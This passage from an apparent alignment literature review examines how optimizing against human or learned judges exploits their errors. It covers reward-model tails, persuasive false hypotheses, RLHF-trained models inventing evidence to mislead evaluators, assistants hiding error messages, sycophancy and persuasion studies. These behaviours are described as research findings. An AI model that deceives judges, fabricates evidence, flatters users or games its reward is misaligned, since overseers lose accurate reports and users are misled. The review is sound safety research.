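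They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The larger model's scores for chatbot-written text roughly followed a bell curve, but its scores for random strings were harder to classify. They then ran a program to search for high-scoring strings. If a model produced the best string from this search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.026, a small gain for a divergence of about 13. But the program could try only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so the search can't rule out a better one.

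Heavy-tailed errors are a bigger problem for a reward model trained to imitate a human judge than for the human judge. A person who rates texts from 1 to 10 can't make an error of 140, and one who gives a probability can't go above 1, but a reward model's output often has no such limit. Developers can add one. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, although it can cause new problems if the true stakes are unbounded, as in stock trading.

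### When the judge errs most on mediocre texts

If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw under heavy optimization is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. They give an example in which the judge is right on average about texts of every quality and has no heavy-tailed errors, yet heavy optimization still fails. In the example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge scores texts perfectly except those within one standard deviation of average quality, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2.

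In this example, about one text in 800 is middling but scores at least 6 because the judge errs in its favor. Only about one in a billion scores at least 6 because it is that good. A program that searches hard enough to find such scores will almost always return a middling text, and searching harder won't help.

Something like this may be common with human judges. Readers can reject nonsense and recognize a proof they are able to check, but they judge competent arguments on unfamiliar subjects less reliably. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on the texts that a search selects for high ratings. If the judge overrates a few per cent of texts by enough, those texts can supply all the winners.

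### A persuasive husky hypothesis

Imitative generalization is exposed to this problem through the prior, because it chooses the hypothesis with the highest sum of log prior and log likelihood. In the husky example, the description "wolf-like dog" and the white-ground rule fit the twenty photos equally well. The description had a log prior of −2 and a total of −4.11, while the rule had a log prior of −9 and a total of −11.11.

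A third text could argue persuasively for the white-ground rule. It could claim that the labels came from sled teams, who call any dog that works on snow a husky, and that breeders' terms are irrelevant to this collection. The story is false, but it answers the objection that a breed shouldn't depend on the ground. If people who read this text give it a log prior of −1 and still label photos by the same rule, the log likelihood stays at −2.11 and the total is −3.11. That is 1 higher than the total for the true description, so the search returns the persuasive text. People who use it give a husky on grass only a 5% chance of being a husky.

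The eloquent wording makes the white-ground rule about 3,000 times as plausible to its readers (e⁸ ≈ 2,980). More photos of huskies on snow don't correct this, because each adds the same amount to both totals. A single photo of a husky on grass would, because it adds a penalty of 0.11 to the true, wolf-like description and 3.00 to the persuasive text, enough to put the true description back ahead.

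Data can therefore correct a persuaded judge only where the competing hypotheses make different predictions about D, the questions with known answers. Where they fit D equally well, the choice between them depends only on the prior, even if their predictions about D′ differ. When D is large, a search gains little by persuading people of claims the data contradict and most by persuading them of claims the data never test.

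A log probability can't rise above zero, so better writing can add at most 2 to the log probability of the true, wolf-like description, but up to 9 to that of the white-ground rule. A search that polishes every hypothesis as far as possible therefore tends to close the gap that made the prior useful.

A perfectly consistent judge would not be swayed by the sled-team story. The third text asserts both the white-ground rule and a story about the labels, and two claims together can't be more probable than either alone. If the bare rule should get a log prior of −9, the longer text should get −9 or less. An argument can legitimately raise the probability of the rule by pointing out something the judge had overlooked, but an invented story contains no evidence. People tend to find a claim more believable when it comes with an explanation, so they may give the longer text a higher probability when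 they should give it a lower one.

### Errors in the copy and errors in the person

Because the search maximizes scores from learned copies of human judges, it can exploit the copies' errors as well as the judges' own. Both kinds of exploit raise the score, but more data affects them very differently.

The retraining step in Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation* can repair errors in the copy. Suppose the copy gives a string of garbled words a log prior of −1. People would judge the string hopeless, and the copy would learn to score it at, say, −15. The search might then find other such strings, but each round of judgments would remove some of them. The repair takes labelers' time and covers only the kinds of text they have seen, but it brings the copy closer to their judgments.

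Retraining has the opposite effect on the sled-team text. Suppose the copy initially gives it −4, having seen few arguments like it, while people give it −1. Retraining on people's scores raises the copy's score for the text, so the search becomes more likely to choose it. The copy now predicts people's scores more accurately but is a worse guide to the truth.

Christiano and colleagues make the same point about models that answer questions. If the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, training favors a model that predicts what people would say over one that reports the truth, because only the model that predicts people reproduces the mistake. More labels from the same people under the same conditions strengthen this effect.

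In principle, developers can tell the two kinds of exploit apart by showing the winning text to more people. If an ordinary reader rejects it, the copy was at fault. If ordinary readers accept it but a reader with more time or knowledge rejects it, the ordinary readers were at fault. This test can't reveal an exploit that no available reader can see, and the schemes are meant for questions where such exploits may occur.

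### Judges who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that RLHF can exploit even a judge who reasons sensibly but has incomplete information. In their example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the judge sees only a log of the results. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention a program, the judge can't be sure whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

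Their model works as follows:

1. Something happens on the computer, and it has a true value G.
2. The judge sees only an observation of it, such as the log.
3. The judge forms a belief about what might have happened, and rates the outcome by its average value under that belief. Call this rating G_obs.
4. When comparing two outcomes, the judge usually picks the one with the higher rating. The probability of picking it rises with the difference.
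5. RLHF treats these choices as if the judge had seen everything, so with enough data it learns G_obs instead of G.

The trained assistant therefore maximizes how good its work looks. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the assistant makes the judge overestimate its work more than the assistant that does the best work would, and earns a higher rating. In overjustification, the assistant makes the judge underestimate its work less than that best assistant would, but does worse work as a result. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour proving how much work they did.

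Their main theorem applies when each outcome always produces the same observation. Suppose that the truly best assistant doesn't get the best possible rating, and that the assistant with the best rating isn't truly the best. Then the top-rated assistant must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Write J for an assistant's average true value, J_obs for its average rating, E⁺ for the average amount by which the judge overestimates its work, and E⁻ for the average underestimate. Then

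J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The top-rated assistant has a higher J_obs than the truly best one but a lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

In the software example, the judge's suspicion determines which failure occurs. A judge who rarely suspects hidden errors teaches the assistant to hide them. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints no message, and a judge who assumes this means the assistant did nothing teaches it to print long logs the judge doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on both examples and found that the behavior changed almost exactly where their equations predicted.

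Skepticism alone can't solve the problem, because too much of it causes other problems. The judge needs the right amount for the assistant being judged. A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved would give accurate ratings on average. But optimization changes the assistant's behavior, so a judge's belief about the assistant that was reasonable before training can be wrong afterwards.

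A developer could instead account for what the judge sees. A developer who knows the judge's beliefs exactly can learn more about G from the judge's choices, but sometimes not enough to determine it. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant also added the command that hides errors. The developer can therefore infer only an average value for the two cases, and can't tell that the judge would object to the hidden command. In four test cases, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behavior. A version that accounted for the judge's limited view learned it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when the choices do determine G, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes about G.

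The analysis carries over fairly naturally to written explanations, since a reader sees the explanation and not the computation behind the answer. It may be too optimistic there, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the judge sees depends only on what happened. They leave out systems that describe their own results, such as a model that writes its own explanation and so determines what the judge sees.

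### Hypotheses too large to judge

A hypothesis z can also be so long that the judge can't see all of it. Someone who can read only a few passages of z may still be able to use it. But the objective also includes the log prior of z as a whole, and Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), doubts that people can supply that prior.

The probabilities of separate statements don't determine the probability that all of them are true. Suppose that z contains 1,000 statements and that a human judge gives each a probability of 0.99. If the statements are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. If they are all paraphrases of one statement, it is 0.99. The log prior is about −10 in the first case and −0.01 in the second. This gap is larger than the one between the two husky rules at the start, even though the judge's verdicts on the individual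 statements are the same in both cases.

People estimate the probability that a few statements are all true by noticing which ones overlap. Irving's example begins with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", continues with paraphrases, and ends with "Tomatoes are usually red". If each statement has a probability of 0.9, then four paraphrases together still have a probability of about 0.9, and adding the statement about tomatoes lowers it to about 0.81.

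Irving argues that we can't sort all the statements into groups of paraphrases and treat the groups as independent when a neural network produces the statements, because it can move smoothly between any two of them. Each step changes the meaning slightly, so every statement overlaps with many neighbors, and there is no natural place to divide the husky group from the tomato group. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points to an earlier experiment in which a language model produced chains of sentences much like this. It also notes the complication that one chain went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If z contains two contradictory statements, the probability that all of z is true is zero, however sensible the rest is.

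Irving hoped that people could judge small groups of statements and that a program could work out the probability of the whole from those judgments. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that this can't be exactly right. Here is one version of the example:

| | Three claims about the roll | Each claim | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
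| Set B | "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

A judge who sees at most two claims at a time can't distinguish the sets, but the claims in set B can never all be true. Someone who wanted the judge to accept set B could truthfully quote the probability of every pair. The same trick works with larger groups, so letting the judge see ten or a hundred claims at once doesn't entirely prevent it.

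Irving describes a related trick called "lie via normalization". The probabilities of competing possibilities must add up to 100%. Suppose ten incompatible theories would each explain some data, and a model discusses each theory in a separate conversation, arguing that it has a 30% chance of being right. Each estimate might persuade its reader, but together they add up to 300%. Irving gives a similar example from economics, based on a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. According to Cowen, government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, meaning it responds strongly to prices, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. A model could recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another, and neither would see the contradiction.

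Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested having two AI systems debate the probability of z in front of a person. One might put it at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁴. They would split z into halves, find the half they disagree about, and keep splitting until the dispute came down to a single sentence. Irving replied that this seemed to assume that judging one or two statements at a time is enough to work out the probability of the whole. Shah answered that the last step would be to judge one sentence given everything else in z, which a person couldn't do immediately, so the debate would have to continue. Irving didn't know what that further debate would look like, and took this as evidence that a workable one might not exist. Evan Hubinger, who published the exchange, proposed letting an opponent point out what the same model would have said on other questions. This would catch the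 contradiction about supply, but he acknowledged that it wouldn't catch an inconsistency spread over too many statements to show to a person. Debates can also fail when a dishonest side hides its error in an argument too long to check.

A search can exploit any of these weaknesses without producing eloquent text. Every statement in z could be plain and reasonable on its own, and the judge could still combine them wrongly.

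### Hypotheses that abandon human concepts

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues assume that all the technical hopes for imitative generalization are met and still find a way for it to fail. In their camera example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people want to know whether the diamond is there. The system may understand how to fool the cameras in ways that human science hasn't discovered, such as corrupting the computer's memory through an obscure property of its transistors. People could use imitative generalization to find the changes to their understanding of the world that would best predict the footage, adopt those changes, and then answer questions about the diamond.

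Christiano and colleagues hope that this would add knowledge about transistors while leaving people's ideas of diamonds and robbers intact. But the picture that predicts best might not include diamonds or robbers, so people who adopted it could predict the footage and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen the diamond. Or the new picture might keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices.

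Changing the meaning of familiar words is close to a persuasion exploit. A hypothesis that uses "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "the cameras will show a diamond" predicts the footage perfectly. The human prior should count against it, but only if people notice the changed meaning.

Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem can be solved. They compare the situation to being handed the code of a simulation that contains our own world. Discovering its rules through science might take tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch the code run might find the parts that correspond to everyday objects within a few years. They wanted a procedure that would recognize the right correspondence for any hypothesis, but didn't have one. They also reject a proposal as soon as they find a plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexample shows that imitative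 generalization isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail.

### Is the whole design a mistake?

Some critics think that better judges can't fix designs of this kind. If a system's only goal is to find whatever gets the highest grade, an input that fools the grader counts as a complete success. The system and the grader work against each other, and improving the grader doesn't change the system's goal. The critics add that this has little to do with the complexity of human values, because a powerful enough system would have the same reason to fool a grader that only counted diamonds or scored games of tic-tac-toe.

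This argument is also a reason to doubt the common assumption that judging is easier than writing. The assumption may hold when the writer is trying to do good work, but this is much less clear when the writer knows how the judge decides and writes to exploit it. Making both more capable doesn't obviously help the judge, because a more capable writer also understands the judge better.

The critics mainly object to AI systems that themselves pursue high grades when making decisions. Training with grades can produce a different kind of system, just as a child praised for working hard may come to care about the work rather than the praise. The criticism therefore applies only partly to RLHF. It applies better to the search for z in imitative generalization, where a program explicitly looks for the highest total. Even if that program is simple and has no understanding of its judges, it will find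 their errors, as the selection calculation shows.

One reply is that the damage depends on how hard the system searches. Someone who compares three plans for next month may overrate the winner a little, but the mistake is rarely a disaster. In the model with normal errors, the overrating grows slowly with the number of texts, from about 0.73 for the top-rated of four to 3.44 for the top-rated of a million. But limiting the search also limits the benefit, and with heavy-tailed errors even a moderate search can fail badly.

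A model trained to imitate human proposals can also keep the search close to what people would propose. If one in a million of these human-like proposals is a persuasion exploit, the chance that a set of 1,000 contains one is at most one in a thousand, so the highest-rated one is an exploit at most that often. This bound is weaker if exploits are more common among human-like proposals, and people write plenty of misleading arguments. The bound also fails for a search that keeps rewriting its candidates in response to their scores, as GEPA does, because the later candidates no longer come from the original distribution.

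Irving questioned the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system will always find a flaw if one exists. Shah had objected to him that judging z in small pieces rests on an approximation, and that as the system becomes more capable, it will eventually find a deceptive argument that exploits the approximation's error. Irving compared the approximation to computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. For a well-designed calculation, mathematicians can prove a limit on the effect of rounding, and no system, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. Judges with known limits on their errors could be safe in the same way, if developers left a large enough margin. But nobody has proved such a limit for human readers, and Irving wasn't sure that the scheme would work. Commenting later on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he said it could be made safe if either the simplified probabilities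 come close enough to what the model knows to fit within the safety margin, or developers find a way to restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

Christiano granted in *Learning the prior* (2020) that the final model could still fail on rare or adversarial inputs. He aimed only to reduce the problem to this ordinary lack of robustness, which developers might then address with some extension of adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs on which a model fails and train it on the correct answers. He argued that they couldn't begin to do this without something like z*, because nobody would know which answers were correct.

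That reply depends on z* being sound. If people using z* can recognize wrong answers, adversarial training can teach the final model to avoid them. But if the search selected z* because it persuaded people of the white-ground rule, they will mark "husky" wrong for a husky on grass, and adversarial training will make the model repeat their mistake more reliably.

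## Experiments that optimize against people's judgments

Theory shows that a search can exploit a judge's errors, but how much this matters depends on which errors people make and how easily the search finds them. Only a few research teams have optimized something for human scores and then had people judge the result.

An early experiment has almost the same form as imitative generalization. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, looked for the predictive model M that maximizes

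p(X | M) × p(M),

where X is the data. The first factor is high when the model predicts accurately, and the second is a prior that the team measured by testing people. Taking logarithms gives a sum like Christiano's, with M in place of the hypothesis z.

Testing people on every possible model would have taken too long, so the team divided the work:

1. A computer trained hundreds of decision trees and kept only the accurate ones. (A decision tree is a flowchart of simple questions that ends in a prediction.) On a dataset about mushrooms, a tree had to tell edible from poisonous ones with at least 95% accuracy.
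2. Participants received a tree and a description of a mushroom, and worked out what the tree would predict. The team timed them.
3. A statistical model used those times to estimate which untested tree people would find quickest, and the team tested that tree next.

Over ten rounds, response times fell to about the same level as those for the best trees chosen by standard measures of simplicity. The search arrived at small trees with short paths for the mushroom data, and at trees that used few facts about each person for the census data on income. The participants were machine learning researchers. In a pilot with online crowd workers, response times varied so much between people that the search wasn't worth running.

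The prior in this experiment measures how quickly people can follow a model, whereas the human prior in imitative generalization measures whether they believe it. "If the ground is white, the dog is a husky" is quick to apply, so it would score well here however implausible people found it. The design also leaves little room for persuasion, because the right response is whatever the tree predicts and the researchers could check every reply. Lage and colleagues showed that it is practical to include people in this kind of search, but they didn't test whether the search finds texts that mislead.

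### When the agreeable answer is wrong

Sycophancy provides a more direct test, because an answer that endorses a user's mistake may please a judge but can't be correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies.

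The team then compared replies that agreed with a misconception against accurate ones. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a language model write 4,096 replies endorsing each one. A reward model picked the most convincing reply for each misconception. This reply was compared with either a bare correction or a correction that explained the mistake.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Much of the reward model's error therefore seems to come from scoring false answers with reasons above true answers without them, which is worrying in a judge of explanations.

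Crowd workers without internet access compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections. They mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers weren't the people who supposedly held the misconceptions, so the sycophantic replies didn't flatter them. When workers chose wrongly, they presumably did so because the false answer was well argued.

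In this experiment, the team had instructed the model to write sycophantic replies, so the result shows what a search can find when its candidates are meant to mislead. Optimizing replies from a model without such instructions had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

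The team also ran a much harder search over replies from the model they had told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the reply that the reward model rated highest out of 4,096 was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have picked a sycophantic reply from the same set about 25% of the time. So in roughly half of these cases, a truthful reply was available but the reward model rated a sycophantic one higher.

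Many researchers have since blamed sycophancy on human preferences, but two studies from late 2026 complicate this explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out that agreeing with someone is often correct. They had an AI model grade how valid each user's claim was and how far each reply agreed with it in three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, which Sharma's team had used; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries.

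| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more with the user | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and part of it is a preference for replies that agree with users who are right. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, they strongly favored replies that took their side. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored replies that didn't. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes could therefore be accurate on most questions and still reward flattery on questions about a quarrel with a friend, and a search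 can exploit that kind of local weakness.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Developers usually train a model to imitate example replies before they train it on preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase came in a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check, when one model's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

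These results make it hard to treat sycophancy in a finished chatbot as proof that a search exploited human judges. They provide less evidence about what heavy optimization does, because the models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and their preference training used fixed sets of better and worse replies instead of searching repeatedly for a higher score. Human preferences could also have influenced the models before the preference stage if the example replies came from older chatbots trained on people's ratings.

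### Training a model and asking people to check it

Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes a model more misleading when nobody tells it to mislead. Their paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, became a standard citation for the claim that it does.

For question answering, they used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that had tempted the most readers. For programming, they used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Both models were fairly small, with 7 billion parameters, and had first learned to imitate human examples.

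The team tried two reward models for question answering. One was task-specific and trained on judgments people made of similar answers and arguments in an earlier study. The other was general and trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a fixed rule rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They saw the question, the passage, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could write their own tests and run the code. The team had trained a larger group and dropped people who were careless or agreed with everything. It paid more for correct judgments and didn't tell the judges whether an output came from the model before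 or after RLHF.

| | Question answering, task-specific reward model | Question answering, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the outputs more often after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. With the task-specific reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

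A little arithmetic shows where the extra approval went. A judgment is wrong if the person rejects a correct output or approves an incorrect one. It follows that

approval rate + error rate = share correct + 2 × share wrong but approved.

If the share of correct outputs didn't change, the increase in approved wrong outputs is half the sum of the increases in approval and readers' error. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which accounts for all the added approval. For the general reward model, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points of added approval. For the task-specific one, it is 10.8 points, more than the total increase in approval of 6.0, so readers must have approved fewer correct answers than before. Wrong outputs therefore gained nearly all the added approval, whereas correct ones would have gained too if RLHF had simply made every output more appealing.

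The judges' comments help explain why the model's wrong answers were easier to spot before RLHF. The model would often begin by defending one option and end up defending the other, or invent a quotation that had nothing to do with the question. After RLHF, it argued consistently for its answer, invented relevant evidence, and picked real passages that seemed to support its answer. Some of its arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect.

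The programs changed in a similar way after RLHF. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Incorrect programs often passed all of the students' tests. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test a student wrote. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed all of the student's.

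People also didn't seem to be trying less hard. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of the judges made more errors on outputs written after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. In question answering, however, this training didn't optimize the models' explanations for approval, and readers often found them unconvincing and said they weren't sure. The explanations didn't help people recognize when the model was right.

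The team also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had scored 99.3% at detecting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, where guessing scores about 50%. On the model trained with RLHF, the team's method did little better than guessing.

### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work. After they trained models with the published code, the models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report tracing this to missing information.

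The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its usual length. The team used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough to settle the question. The model in training could therefore usually only guess and then argue for its guess.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so they could not check quotations and could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

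Chandna and colleagues then reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer language model that could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. In the original setup, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50% during RLHF. In the corrected setup, it rose from 49% to 72%.

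The team had made several changes at once, so they ran another version with the new model and instructions but with the story text still missing. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the story. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this version it didn't. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed that effect, and the team didn't determine which.

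In their reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming model. They report having a limited academic computing budget. The missing human study matters most, because a more accurate model's errors could still be more persuasive. The model was right 72% of the time, but nobody has measured how often people would believe its wrong answers.

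They found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In the forum version of the reanalysis (December 2025), they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result therefore seems more reliable than the question-answering result, though its reward was a rule the researchers wrote, not a model that had learned from people.

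In a reply included in the forum version, the original team says that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and that they never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. They withheld the story to imitate real supervision, in which people don't have time to check a long article. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They stand by their conclusion but accept that what counts as unintended deception is debatable.

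The defense of withholding the story is only partly convincing. People can't read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, but they can look for a quotation, and the readers in the study had the passage in front of them. The reward model had much less information than the people whose judgment it was supposed to predict. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier study, which supplied the human judgments, had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the other models' inputs, so few readers would have realized that the reward model wasn't given the story.

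The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that standard RLHF misleads people, and its estimates for question answering are probably too high. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions.

### What a judge without the facts can reward

Two of the original study's findings hold despite the criticism. First, people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, whatever caused the model to write them. Second, the model had learned to persuade a reward model that had no access to the story, and the same arguments worked on people who had access to it. Exploits found on a learned copy of the judge can therefore transfer to human judges, at least when those judges are short of time.

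If a judge sees only an argument and can't check its claims, equally polished arguments for A and B get the same score. Training then doesn't favor the correct answer, and the model can raise its score only by arguing better. Once the judge can consult the story, the correct answer has an advantage because the model can quote more genuine text in its favor. The rise from 49% to 72% is consistent with this. The reward model in that run was trained on ordinary people's votes rather than an answer key, and it still pushed the model towards correct answers once it had the relevant text.

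Withholding the story was an unrealistic mistake for current chatbots, but it is closer to the intended use of imitative generalization and explanation-based reward, which are both for questions on which people lack the facts. The comparison is inexact because imitative generalization also tests each hypothesis against known answers, which the question-answering reward didn't do.

The experiments also omit the case that matters most for these proposals, in which the model has the information needed to answer and the judge doesn't. Neither the model nor the reward model had enough of the story in the original setup, and both had all of it in the corrected one. An obvious next experiment would give the full story only to the model. This might make true answers easier for the model to defend, even to a judge without the full story, or it might help the model produce more convincing false answers.

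### Models optimized to change people's minds

In research on political persuasion, the training is meant to change people's minds. This research is useful for measuring how much a search can increase persuasion and what happens to accuracy when it isn't rewarded, but it is a poor model of a developer who wants accurate answers.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published later that year, is the largest such study. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model that was trying to persuade them. The team compared the final ratings with those of people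 who had no persuasive conversation.

To optimize for persuasion, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They then used it as a reward model for best-of-n selection, choosing the reply with the highest predicted persuasion from 12 candidates at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment.

With open models from Meta's Llama family, this selection from a dozen candidates increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 points. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Training the open models to imitate the 9,270 most persuasive conversations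 instead didn't reliably help.

The same selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Imitating persuasive conversations increased it by 4.89 points without making the models more persuasive. The team used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

A fall of 2.22 points is small, but other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence. With it, 62% of the claims by a 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 29.7% of claims were inaccurate with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with 16.0% on average.

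The number of claims a model made mattered more for persuasion than whether the claims were false. Comparing different instructions, the team estimated that each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions, false claims didn't add to persuasion once the team accounted for the total number of claims. When the team told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a side effect of trying to produce many facts quickly.

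The number of claims explains only part of the reward model's effect. Its selections contained 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The model must also have selected for something else that influences people, but the study doesn't identify it.

These results show a less sinister failure than the invented statistics about open-access publishing. A search for persuasive text can reduce accuracy without favoring false statements, if it favors something else that makes mistakes more common, such as a large quantity of evidence. A reader who is impressed by the amount of evidence and checks none of it would reward this, unlike one who rejects the text after finding a single false claim.

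A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that quantity matters. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

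The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached group disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Only length is likely to matter to someone judging a written hypothesis, since the text is finished before they start reading. A limit on length might weaken a persuasive z, but the AI that wrote 51-word messages was still as persuasive as champion debaters who had trained against it.

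## Experiments that vary the explanation a person reads

A search can find a persuasion exploit only if people are susceptible to one. Researchers can look for such weaknesses without running a search, by giving people the same question with different explanations and comparing their judgments. These experiments don't test whether an optimizer would find the weaknesses.

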